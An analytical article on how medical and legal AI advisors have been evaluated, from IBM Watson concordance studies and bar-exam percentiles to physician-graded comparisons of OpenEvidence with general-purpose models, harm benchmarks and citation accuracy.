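Much of the disagreement between Watson and doctors came from differences in insurance coverage, cost and national practice, rather than from either side being wrong about the medicine. Researchers in South Korea found that their national insurance didn't cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer. According to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, cost was the main reason for disagreement in one Chinese review. Doctors at Guy's Cancer Centre in London identified four points on which American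 and British practice differed. When Martin and colleagues counted those differences as agreement, Watson's match with local decisions on the specific treatment rose from 70% to 89%, with no change to Watson itself. The higher figure assumed that IBM could retrain the system for Britain, and Martin and colleagues thought that doing this for every country might cost too much to be worthwhile.

Agreement was highest at a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, where doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. A manager of the Watson program at its parent hospital described this to STAT as a success. Patients may well have benefited, if the alternative was a generalist's guess. But the figure is worthless as a measure of accuracy, because those doctors had no independent opinion to compare with Watson's.

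### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose that each case has one right treatment, that the doctors choose it in 85% of cases, and that the system agrees with them in 93%. If all the disagreements fall on cases the doctors got right, the system is right in 78% of cases. If the doctors were wrong in every disputed case and the system was right, it is right in 92%. In general, with agreement *a* and the doctors' accuracy *r*, the system's accuracy *s* lies in this range:

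a + r − 1 ≤ s ≤ 1 − |a − r|

The lower limit is zero if a + r is less than 1. A system that was always right would agree with the doctors only 85% of the time, so it would have lower concordance than a system that copied them exactly and was wrong in 15% of cases. In reality, many cancers have several acceptable treatments, so a disagreement may not mean that either the system or the doctors made an error.

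Suwanvecho and colleagues paired treatments that doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok had given in 2017 and 2018 with Watson's top option for the same patient. The doctors had not seen Watson's advice. A panel of experienced oncologists then rated each pair without knowing which treatment came from the software. IBM paid for the study.

Watson's treatment and the treating doctors' were identical in 166 of 313 pairs. Across all 313 pairs, the panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 (24%) and the doctors' in 47 (15%), including 28 in which it rejected both. For a 75-year-old with lung cancer, the panel thought Watson's chemotherapy too toxic at that age. For one patient with rectal cancer, it considered both treatments out of date. When the panel found both options acceptable but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times.

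This is much more informative than a concordance rate, because it shows that the treating doctors were often wrong by their own colleagues' standards, and that Watson was wrong more often. But the panel never reviewed the identical pairs, so it would have missed any mistake that Watson and the doctors shared. It also defined "acceptable" as following the hospital's own practice, so its ratings still partly measured agreement with that practice. Evaluators of MYCIN, the Stanford expert system, had used a similar design in 1979. They had specialists rate its antibiotic choices alongside those of human doctors without telling them which were which. MYCIN's choices got a 65% acceptability rating, slightly above the best of the five faculty members.

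Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how much concordance we can reasonably expect from a system. In the London study, four consultants judged the cases in two separate pairs, then all four agreed on a standard. One pair's choice of specific treatment matched that standard in 93% of cases and the other's in 82%, so a system at 89% can't be said to fall short of human consistency there. But agreement that high also leaves doctors little to learn from the system. When the pairs saw Watson's suggestions, one pair changed its decision in one of 213 cases and the other in three.

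### The internal documents and the end of the product

When the Indian study's first results came out, its co-author Andrew Norden, an IBM health executive, said they weren't meant to prove either side right, Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports. He said 90% agreement validated the system as useful. But his slides for IBM's managers in June and July 2017, which STAT obtained and reported a year later, cited "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to one of the presentations, the design of IBM's agreement studies left little chance of an unfavourable result. Norden warned that a rigorous study at that stage could embarrass the company or seriously damage its business. One doctor at a Florida hospital that helped promote Watson had told IBM that the system was useless for most cases.

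The slides' main example was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug whose label carries the most serious type of US warning against use in patients with severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this was part of IBM's system testing and that no real patient had received the advice, but its reply covered only that case. IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation" in a statement quoted in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018). It pointed to 11 software updates in a year, 230 hospitals and 84,000 patients, but didn't say whether any of those patients had received unsafe advice. Morris wrote that no patients were harmed, but STAT had reported only that there was no mention of harm in the documents.

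The Bangkok study gives some reason to think the problem went beyond test cases. For one patient with advanced lung cancer, Watson again recommended a combination with bevacizumab, which the panel rejected because of the bleeding risk and cost. That patient may not have been bleeding already, so the error was probably less serious. The treating doctor had chosen a different regimen without consulting Watson.

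IBM seems to have let Watson for Oncology lapse without much of an announcement, and by 2023 Martin and colleagues were describing it in the past tense. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, had already shelved a separate Watson-based advisor after spending more than three years and $60 million on it. IBM discontinued another product, Watson for Genomics, in 2020 (Advisory Board, 2021). In January 2022 it agreed to sell the data business of its Watson Health division to a private equity firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The sale didn't include the core Watson technology. TechTarget's *IBM offloads Watson Health business data, analytics* lists databases and imaging software among the assets, but not the oncology advisor.

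### ROSS Intelligence

Something similar happened in law on a smaller scale. ROSS Intelligence, a legal start-up that used Watson technology, began in 2014, and its promoters called its product the first artificially intelligent lawyer. In 2016 the American firm BakerHostetler announced that it would use ROSS in its bankruptcy practice, and the announcement made headlines around the world.

There was little public evidence. The main study was a 2017 Blue Hill Research report that ROSS commissioned. Sixteen legal researchers worked through seven bankruptcy questions, some with ROSS and some with only conventional search. Those with ROSS finished 22% to 30% faster, depending on the type of conventional search. The report also covered the relevance of the results and the users' confidence, but researchers can work quickly and feel confident and still reach the wrong legal conclusion.

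Nobody seems to have published a concordance rate for ROSS like those for Watson, and it isn't obvious whose judgment could have served as the standard. Hospitals have tumour boards that meet to agree on a treatment, but in a lawsuit two sets of competent lawyers are paid to reach opposite conclusions, and a court may settle the question only years later, if ever.

ROSS closed because of a lawsuit, so its failure is very weak evidence about how accurate it was. Thomson Reuters sued it in May 2020 for copying Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write, to train its software. That December, ROSS announced that it would shut down because it couldn't afford the case. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that ROSS had infringed copyright in more than 2,000 headnotes and rejected its fair-use defence, and ROSS appealed.

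### Licensing and bar exams

Exam scores avoid one fault of concordance, because examiners have checked the answers in advance. OpenEvidence announced in 2023 that its system was the first to score above 90% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and in August 2025 that it was the first to score 100%. The real exam's questions are secret, so claims like these rest on publicly available practice questions.

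A perfect exam score is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Human candidates pass with roughly 60% of answers correct, and nobody thinks a doctor who scored 95% is proportionally safer than one who scored 85%. Even if a system makes no mistakes on 300 questions, its true error rate on questions of the same kind could be as high as 1%. The larger problem is that doctors ask a different kind of question. An exam question describes the patient, includes the facts needed to answer, and offers a short list of options, one of which is right. The physician who asked OpenEvidence how soon to recheck a patient's blood sugar after childbirth gave it no options to choose from.

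When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers. The "top 10%" figure was repeated much more widely than the score. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023) reported nearly the same score. Two of its four authors worked for Casetext, which was launching CoCounsel on the same model.

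Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, showed that GPT-4's percentile depended on the comparison group. The reported figure seems to have been based on people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed the previous July and tend to score lower. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 fell below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays, which are closest to what lawyers write, it was at about the 15th percentile among those who passed.

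GPT-4 still scored above every state's pass mark, and Martínez's analysis supported its multiple-choice result. He had less confidence in the essay marks, because the graders hadn't followed the bar examiners' official procedure. Current models are far stronger, and passing a bar exam no longer distinguishes leading models from each other. The episode is mainly useful as a warning about percentiles, since a company can raise its product's percentile by choosing a weaker comparison group.

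### Diagnosis from published cases and emergency records

Cases written for specialists are a harder test than licensing questions. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published the most prominent such study in *Science* in April 2026. They tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Adam Rodman, the physician who uses general-purpose models for second opinions on tricky cases, was a senior author.

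In one part of the study, o1 received 143 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal publishes these cases because they are difficult. In each one, an expert reasons through the history and test results in front of colleagues before learning the final diagnosis. The model wrote its own list of possible diagnoses without being given options. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and first in 52%.

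Which of the two figures matters depends on the doctor's experience. A specialist who is stuck might find a list useful if it contains the answer three times out of four, and can quickly dismiss the wrong suggestions. A less experienced doctor may order tests for several of the wrong suggestions, or stop at the first one, which was wrong nearly half the time.

The other part used the records of 76 patients who had come to a Boston emergency department. At triage, when little more than a nurse's notes and vital signs were available, o1 named the exact diagnosis or something very close to it in 67% of cases. Two attending physicians who read the same records did so in 55% and 50%, so o1 led the better of the two by nine patients. The gap narrowed as more information became available. Other physicians graded all the answers without knowing who had written them.

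These results are strong, and newer models would presumably do better. They show that a model can know a great deal of medicine and reason well from a case that someone else has prepared. They reflect more than exam technique, because the emergency records were real, messy and written for other purposes.

A published case gives the model facts that somebody has already gathered. It might mention a patient's trip abroad because a doctor thought to ask about it and the author, who knew the diagnosis, kept it in. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps by having models question a simulated patient instead of reading a finished case. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice diagnosis fell from 82% with finished cases to 63% with simulated patients. GPT-4 is old now, and later models probably ask better questions, but a score on prepared cases can't show whether they do. When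 a doctor uses the advisor, the doctor questions the patient, so the advisor's accuracy depends partly on what the doctor notices and types in.

Diagnostic scores also give every error the same weight. Missing a torn aorta loses one point, and so does confusing two viruses that both clear up in a week. Emergency doctors, by contrast, first rule out whatever could kill the patient in the next few hours, and often leave the final diagnosis to someone else. The two physicians in the *Science* study were specialists in internal medicine, and their task was to name the diagnosis. Comparing the AI with emergency doctors at identifying who needed urgent treatment might have produced a result more or less favorable to the AI.

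Nor did any treating doctor see o1's answers, so the study couldn't show whether they would have changed anyone's care.

### Contamination

A further problem with any score on published questions is that the model's training data may already contain the questions or answers, which researchers call contamination. Student websites share practice questions for licensing exams along with answers and explanations, and later articles discuss a journal's difficult cases. Developers who collect large amounts of text can easily include a test by accident.

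The effect on a score is simple to work out. If a model would answer a share *p* of new questions correctly, and has memorized the answers to a share *m* of the test, its score will be

m + (1 − m)p

If a model has memorized the answers to 30% of an exam and gets 80% of the other questions right, it scores 86%. If it has memorized half the exam, it scores 90%. People outside the company usually don't know how much the model has memorized, so they can't infer its ability from its score.

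A system that searches a library while taking a test may also find the answer there. OpenEvidence has a content partnership with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so on that journal's cases it might retrieve the published solution. That would be a perfectly good way for a doctor to get an answer, but it would not show how well the system handles a new patient.

A perfect score can be suspicious, because answer keys contain mistakes. Google researchers had physicians recheck MedQA, a large set of questions in the style of the medical licensing exam, and concluded that 7.4% of the questions were unfit for testing. Some lacked necessary information, some had a wrong answer in the key, and others had more than one defensible answer. A system that scored 100% on such a set would have to reproduce the key's mistakes, which is easier from memory than by reasoning. How far this applies to OpenEvidence's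 result depends on which practice questions it used and how carefully they were checked.

Researchers can test for memorized answers by changing the questions slightly. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 medical questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model that reasons its way to the original answer should detect that it is missing. Accuracy fell for all six models, by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and by 38 for Llama 3.3. Memorization doesn't explain the whole drop, since people also find such questions harder. But the models trained to reason step by step lost much less accuracy than the others, which suggests that the others had relied more on familiar patterns.

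Another way to check for contamination is to compare results on cases published before and after the model's training data ends. The 2024 preprint of the *Science* study did this for the journal cases. The correct diagnosis was on o1's list in 79.8% of the 109 older cases and in 73.5% of the 34 newer ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but 34 newer cases are too few for a gap of this size to be significant. The figures are compatible with no contamination and also with a true drop of more than 20 points. The emergency records are very unlikely to have been in o1's training data, because they were private hospital documents.

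## Medical answers graded by physicians

Most questions that doctors send to an advisor have no answer key, so researchers have to ask other doctors to judge the answers. Three studies did this in the summer of 2026 with OpenEvidence and its competitors. One found that general-purpose models gave better answers than the specialized tools, and the other two found the opposite.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

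On 12 June, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Two of their three sets of questions were public: 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI released with marking criteria. The third was a private set of 100 queries that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's own secure version of GPT. Both specialized tools did worse than all three general-purpose models on every set, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

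The HealthBench result is hard to interpret because the three general-purpose models also graded the answers, by majority vote. The original manuscript's design was even weaker, according to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only grader, the benchmark was also OpenAI's, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the top scorers. A reviewer called this circular and complained that no physician had graded anything. The researchers then added the 100 NYU queries, which the same reviewer argued should be the main evidence. Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, who were not involved in the study, also told Spichak that they found the NYU queries the most compelling part.

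Twelve American physicians graded the answers to those queries without knowing which system had written them. Three of the twelve, picked at random, scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The researchers added a sixth system, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. Google's summary got 3.27, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. All twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the specialized tools.

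The gaps are modest and may reflect medical knowledge less than the paper's title suggests. OpenEvidence's lowest mark was 2.84, for clarity, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication. If the overall score is an unweighted average of the four marks, a clarity mark of 3.5 would have raised OpenEvidence's score to about 3.4 and closed more than half of its gap with Claude.

UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries. Google's summary declined 6%, and the other systems declined 1% to 3%. UpToDate's average depends heavily on how the physicians scored refusals. If refusals got 2 points on average, its answers averaged 3.44. If refusals got 1 point, its answers averaged 3.68, higher than Gemini's score. A refusal is usually less dangerous than a wrong answer because the doctor can look elsewhere, but frequent refusals make a tool less useful.

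The physicians could also flag an answer as harmful or as containing a hallucination. The systems didn't differ significantly on either flag (P = 0.55 for harm and 0.42 for hallucination). But with only 100 queries and few flagged answers, the study could have detected only a large difference, so this result doesn't show that the systems are equally safe.

The physicians often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Here it was between 0.10 and 0.20, and its inventor, Klaus Krippendorff, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions below about 0.67. The researchers pointed out that 89% to 95% of scores were within one point of each other, but that is easy to achieve on a four-point scale when most scores are 3 or 4. The overall ranking is more reliable than any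 single score because each system's average on each quality comes from 300 ratings, so random disagreements largely cancel out.

The much higher score for agreement about harm can't show that the physicians recognized the same answers as dangerous. That score was 0.86 on a different measure, which corresponds to two physicians giving the same verdict 93% of the time. Two physicians who each flagged 3.6% of answers at random would agree just as often.

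### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence and UpToDate publicly criticized the study. Kucharski notes in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence's critique began with contamination. The company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the study compared a model trained on the test answers with one whose makers had chosen to exclude them. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at the company that owns UpToDate, objected that the LLMs that score HealthBench "tend to reward family resemblance".

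These are good objections to the two public sets, and the researchers acknowledged both in the paper. The objections don't apply to the NYU queries, which nobody outside the hospital had seen and which physicians graded. OpenEvidence complained instead that the researchers hadn't been open about how they selected those queries. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, since the researchers had released only examples, and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a good answer.

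OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. The company said the NYU team had asked to use its programming interface (API) to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as their institution and the journal required. They had submitted the paper in December 2025, six months before it came out. An interest in a rival product could have influenced which queries the team picked, but it's harder to see how it could have influenced the twelve physicians, who didn't know whose answers they were reading.

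OpenEvidence has been inconsistent about exam-style tests. Nadler told Palmer in July that the company would give researchers API access only case by case, and not for multiple-choice benchmarks. In September it announced a perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

### The study with OpenEvidence's own questions

Three days after the NYU paper appeared, OpenEvidence proposed a new comparison to another group of researchers. Feng and colleagues posted the results less than two weeks later. Their question set, Real-POCQi, consists of 620 questions, covering 30 specialties, that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in a single week. The researchers put the questions to OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and gave the general-purpose models web search.

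The graders were 149 practicing physicians in 36 states. Each compared pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty and judged which was better, and by how much, on five qualities. Software displayed all the answers in the same format. For the main result, physicians saw the text without citations, while a separate group saw the citations too. The researchers also used 187 questions from HealthBench.

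They summarized the judgments as a win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. A system that wins half its comparisons, loses a quarter and ties the rest has a win difference of 25 points. OpenEvidence's win differences against the other three systems were as follows:

| Quality | Citations hidden (main result) | Citations shown | HealthBench questions | Counting only "much better" |
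|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25 | 36 | 14 | 10 |
| Clinical utility | 30 | 46 | 25 | 20 |
| Completeness | 31 | 52 | 19 | 17 |
| Verifiability | 26 | 60 | 25 | 12 |
| Source quality | 39 | 59 | 28 | 19 |

OpenEvidence came first on every quality in every version of the analysis. Its accuracy lead falls from 25 points to 10 when only "much better" counts as a win, so much of that lead comes from mild preferences. In the main result, its largest lead was for source quality, which is odd because those physicians couldn't see the citations. They had to judge by the guidelines and trials named in the text, or by their general impression of the answer. If general impressions also influenced the other marks, the five leads partly reflect the same overall preference.

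OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped design the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, though no author is affiliated with the company. Feng, who did the statistical analysis, fixed the method in advance and did not know which system was which. These precautions protect the analysis, but they can't correct for the selection of questions and graders.

OpenEvidence emailed invitations to 12,000 physicians, and 149 of them (1.2%) completed the evaluation. An invitation from the company may have appealed more to doctors who like its product. Some may also have guessed from the invitation whose tool was being tested, though not which answer came from it. Registered users gave OpenEvidence an accuracy lead of 34 points, but physicians who had never held an account still gave it a lead of 23, so loyalty is unlikely to explain the whole result.

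### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, the questions came from users of a product on the winning side. NYU's clinicians had typed theirs into a version of GPT, and Real-POCQi's physicians into OpenEvidence. Doctors learn what a tool is good at and send it those questions, so each set probably favored the product it came from. An older study had a similar problem. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) used 50 questions that could be answered by comparing two treatments in groups of patients, and excluded questions about dosage. That selection probably favored ChatRWD, one of the five systems tested, which runs a new study of patient records on demand.

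Oermann gave Palmer a more specific explanation, that NYU's queries were short and those in Feng's study were far longer. The 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues printed don't support this very well. Each is a single sentence or less, and the longest has about 30 words.

The source of the questions doesn't fully explain the different results either, because both teams also used HealthBench, where the general-purpose models won in the NYU study but OpenEvidence won in Feng's. The NYU study's use of LLMs as judges could have biased its results, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. When Feng and colleagues had the three general-purpose models grade the same pairs as the physicians, the models favored their own answers, especially on accuracy, but generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has since used all 620 questions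 to study eight models' bias toward their own answers.

OpenEvidence's answers may have changed between the two studies. The NYU team had no API access, so it copied answers by hand from the website, some in September 2025 and others in February 2026. Feng and colleagues used the API in June 2026 and put every system's answers in the same layout. The shared layout would have reduced any disadvantage from OpenEvidence's formatting, and clarity was its lowest score in the NYU study. Outdated versions can't explain the general-purpose models' loss, because GPT and Claude were newer in Feng's study and both teams tested Gemini 3.1 Pro.

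The graders differed too. NYU used twelve, all from one institution according to Feng and colleagues. It apparently didn't match them to questions in their own field. Ghassemi suggested that overall ratings favor general-purpose models because these models are more fluent and conversational. Specialists may be less impressed by fluency and more likely to notice that an answer relies on an outdated guideline. But Feng's graders may not be typical specialists, because the response rate was about 1%.

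Head-to-head judgments can also produce a different winner from absolute scores, even with the same answers and graders. Suppose a tool's answers are one point better than a rival's on 60 questions out of 100, three points worse on 25, and equal on the rest. The tool wins 35 more comparisons than it loses, but its average score is 0.15 points lower. There is no sign that OpenEvidence failed badly on a quarter of the NYU queries, so this effect probably contributed little here. More generally, a preference for one answer doesn't show that either answer was safe to follow.

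Finally, the NYU physicians didn't grade citations, while two of the five qualities graded in Feng's study concerned sources. Grading sources clearly helped OpenEvidence, whose lead in verifiability more than doubled when physicians could see the citations. But it doesn't explain why OpenEvidence also led in accuracy among physicians who saw only the text.

The two studies differ less on accuracy than their headline results suggest. The NYU researchers described OpenEvidence's correctness as comparable to the other models' and attributed its low score to a lack of clarity. Feng's physicians found it more accurate, often by a small margin. Neither result gives doctors much reason to expect more accurate answers to everyday questions from a general-purpose model than from OpenEvidence.

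### Measuring potential harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for weighing how much harm a mistake could do, which neither of those studies did. A version posted in July 2026 gives results for 20 LLMs and four specialized tools.

The researchers started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. They selected 100, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Eight LLMs then proposed everything a doctor might do in each case, including bad ideas. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 options, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug.

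Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 meant that omitting the step could cause severe harm (an error of omission), and a rating of 1 meant that taking it could cause severe harm (an error of commission). Ratings from 4 to 6 meant that the step was debatable. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. An LLM-based grader compared each system's plan with these ratings. It agreed with physicians (kappa of 0.80) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.78).

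In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. She had turned blue, and her blood pressure and heart rate had become unstable. Her doctor asked whether she could continue the drug. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, answered that it was reasonable to give the next infusion slowly, after preventive drugs.

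The LLMs' plans contained a potentially severe error in 8.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. For the four specialized tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, the range was 2.9% to 5.4%, and the differences among the four were not statistically significant. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. The researchers also scored a plan of doing nothing, which had more potential for harm than any of the LLMs' plans.

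The 24.6% rate describes what could happen if a doctor carried out the plan exactly and added nothing, in cases the researchers had picked for their clinical significance. It therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of patients would come to harm. The grader was also strict, often counting a step as missing when the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up.

The main score combines precision, which falls when a plan includes inappropriate steps, with recall, which falls when it leaves out appropriate ones. Items are weighted by potential harm, with 24 for severe, 8 for moderate and 1 for mild. Suppose a case calls for one step whose omission could cause severe harm, two in the moderate category and four in the mild one. The total weight is 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. A plan that omits only the most important step has a recall of 20/44, or 45%, compared with 55% for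 a plan that includes only that step.

This weighting makes sense for safety, but the ratings didn't account for cost. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician who likes OpenEvidence, told Spichak that following every one of its recommendations for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources". A tool that proposes many precautions, whatever their cost, can score well on *First, do NOHARM* as long as few of them are medically inappropriate.

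Part of the specialized tools' lead may come from the instructions their makers build in. General-purpose models did best when the researchers' prompt asked for a complete plan, while the specialized tools tended to do better without that prompt. A doctor using a general-purpose model could presumably get some of this benefit by asking for a complete plan. In another test, having one model review another's plan reduced errors if the final reviewer was a strong model. Reviewers from a different company worked better than a model checking its own work.

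OpenEvidence and several other companies could also, in principle, have tuned their products to the sample cases, because they gave Wu and colleagues API access only after the team had published those cases and the scoring method in June. But the team had kept 70% of the cases private. To see what cheating would look like, they gave one model the public answers and trained another on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones, and none of the products showed that pattern. The comparison omits UpToDate Expert AI because its owner didn't provide API access.

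### Why omissions are hard to notice

An omission is harder for a doctor to catch than a false statement, because nothing on the page prompts a question. Suppose a doctor asks how to treat iron-deficiency anemia in a 68-year-old man. The advisor recommends iron tablets, gives the right dose, explains when to repeat the blood test and cites a real guideline for each statement. But it doesn't mention that a man of this age needs an examination of his stomach and bowel, since a slowly bleeding cancer may be the cause. The doctor could confirm every statement against its source and still miss a cancer.

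Checking an answer line by line works much better for finding false statements than for finding omissions. To notice an omission, a doctor has to know what a complete answer would contain, and doctors often consult an advisor because they don't. Good answers in the past make omissions harder to notice, because they give the doctor less reason to suspect that the current answer is incomplete. Doctors can guard against this by writing down their own plan before reading the advisor's and comparing the two.

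The physician trial in *First, do NOHARM* gives some evidence that this comparison would be worthwhile. The researchers recruited 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six of the cases. For two cases they could use internet search and reference works but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The researchers varied the order of these conditions across physicians, and the automated grader marked all 606 plans.

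Access to AI improved the physicians' scores only modestly, and physicians with AI still scored below the leading models alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent GPT-5.4 any messages, and those 72 averaged 1.8 per case. Plans written after longer exchanges were no better. The researchers read the transcripts and found many appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4 that the physicians had left out of their plans.

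If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's. The physicians must therefore have thought of worthwhile steps that GPT-5.4 missed. This means physicians can at least sometimes fill in what an advisor misses, but in this trial they made too little use of its recommendations.

The trial probably overstates how far the physicians fell behind. A busy doctor writing a prescription may intend to give the usual warnings without writing them down, and the strict grader would count them as missing. The cases were also puzzling but rarely urgent outpatient problems, the kind generalists already refer to specialists, so the result may not apply to hospital wards or routine visits.

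### Whether the citations support the answers

Doctors could check an advisor's statements more easily if they could rely on its citations. OpenEvidence now seems to invent very few references, if any. A check of 4,979 of its references confirmed none as fabricated. If they were a fair sample, the true fabrication rate is probably below about 0.06%, not counting any references the checkers couldn't classify.

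*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a smaller study about surgery for a birth defect of the penis, compares OpenEvidence with general-purpose models. Two reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations. They classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. They found no fabrications among Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 citations, but 34 were references to guidelines too vague for a reader to look up. These general-purpose models are old, and the cardiology reviews described earlier suggest that newer ones with web search rarely cite papers that don't exist.

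OpenEvidence has little opportunity to invent a source because it cites documents it has just retrieved from its library, though those documents may not always support what it says. Philip and Kurian report Nadler's claim that the company has used only material that copyright law allows it to use, at first from American government agencies and later under licence from publishers.

*Citation integrity in the AI era* advises journal editors to check separately whether a reference exists, whether its details are correct, and whether the article supports the claim, since a reference can pass the first two checks even when the article contradicts the claim.

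Few studies have measured support separately. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* assessed whether sources supported the statements that GPT-5.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 made about gum disease. But its middle category combined minor errors in a reference's details with partial support for the claim, and its lowest category combined invented references with real but irrelevant ones. Counting these problems separately would have been more useful, because partial support for a drug dose could mislead a doctor in a way that a wrong page number would not.

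The most direct evidence comes from *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested several LLMs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. If these errors were independent, even five-statement responses would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so the errors must have clustered in certain responses.

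Current models still seem to have difficulty applying the literature to a particular patient. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten LLMs in Chinese on 1,536 items written by physicians, with each medical claim in the marking criteria linked to a passage in a source. On questions about what guidelines say, the models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1. In realistic laboratory scenarios, they averaged 0.770 for picking out the relevant clinical information, but only 0.165 for matching it to the right evidence and 0.160 for making recommendations. The automated grader was less reliable on the use of evidence than elsewhere, so the exact figures are uncertain, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

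Companies have begun to assess the quality of their own answers. In July 2026 OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which uses an LLM to give each response a letter grade based on factors such as the design of the cited studies and the strength of their results. Doximity has specialists review a sample of its answers for accuracy, strength of evidence and bias. A grade for study design could help a doctor tell a large randomized trial from a handful of case reports, but it would not show whether the trial tested a different dose or excluded patients like the one being treated.

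## Legal answers checked by lawyers

In 2023 and 2024, lawyers choosing an AI research tool had to rely mostly on the sellers' claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Casetext said CoCounsel "does not make up facts", and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* quotes all three statements and notes that none of the companies had offered clear evidence for them.

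### What "hallucination-free" covers

LexisNexis promises less than its phrase suggests. Jeff Pfeifer, a chief product officer at the company, told Legal Dive in a statement that a linked citation is one the user can open through a hyperlink, and that a citation without a link is one the company couldn't validate against its own collection. The company wrote in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its promise was "not perfection", only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations.

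In other words, the promise is only that the linked document exists and will open. The document may not support the sentence before the link. *Hallucination-Free?* points out that a tool could keep this promise by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision on school segregation. Even this limited promise may not always have been kept. The article mentions a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025, though those citations may have had no links.

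Thomson Reuters executives used "hallucination" in two ways. One seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations. Another, in a press release, defined hallucinations as responses that sound plausible but are "completely false". By that definition, an answer with one false paragraph out of five would not count as a hallucination.

### The Stanford tests of 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* tested the tools on 202 legal questions. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, filed the questions in a public registry before testing, which kept them from quietly dropping any that the tools answered well. They reworded a few questions during the tests, but leaving those out barely changed the results.

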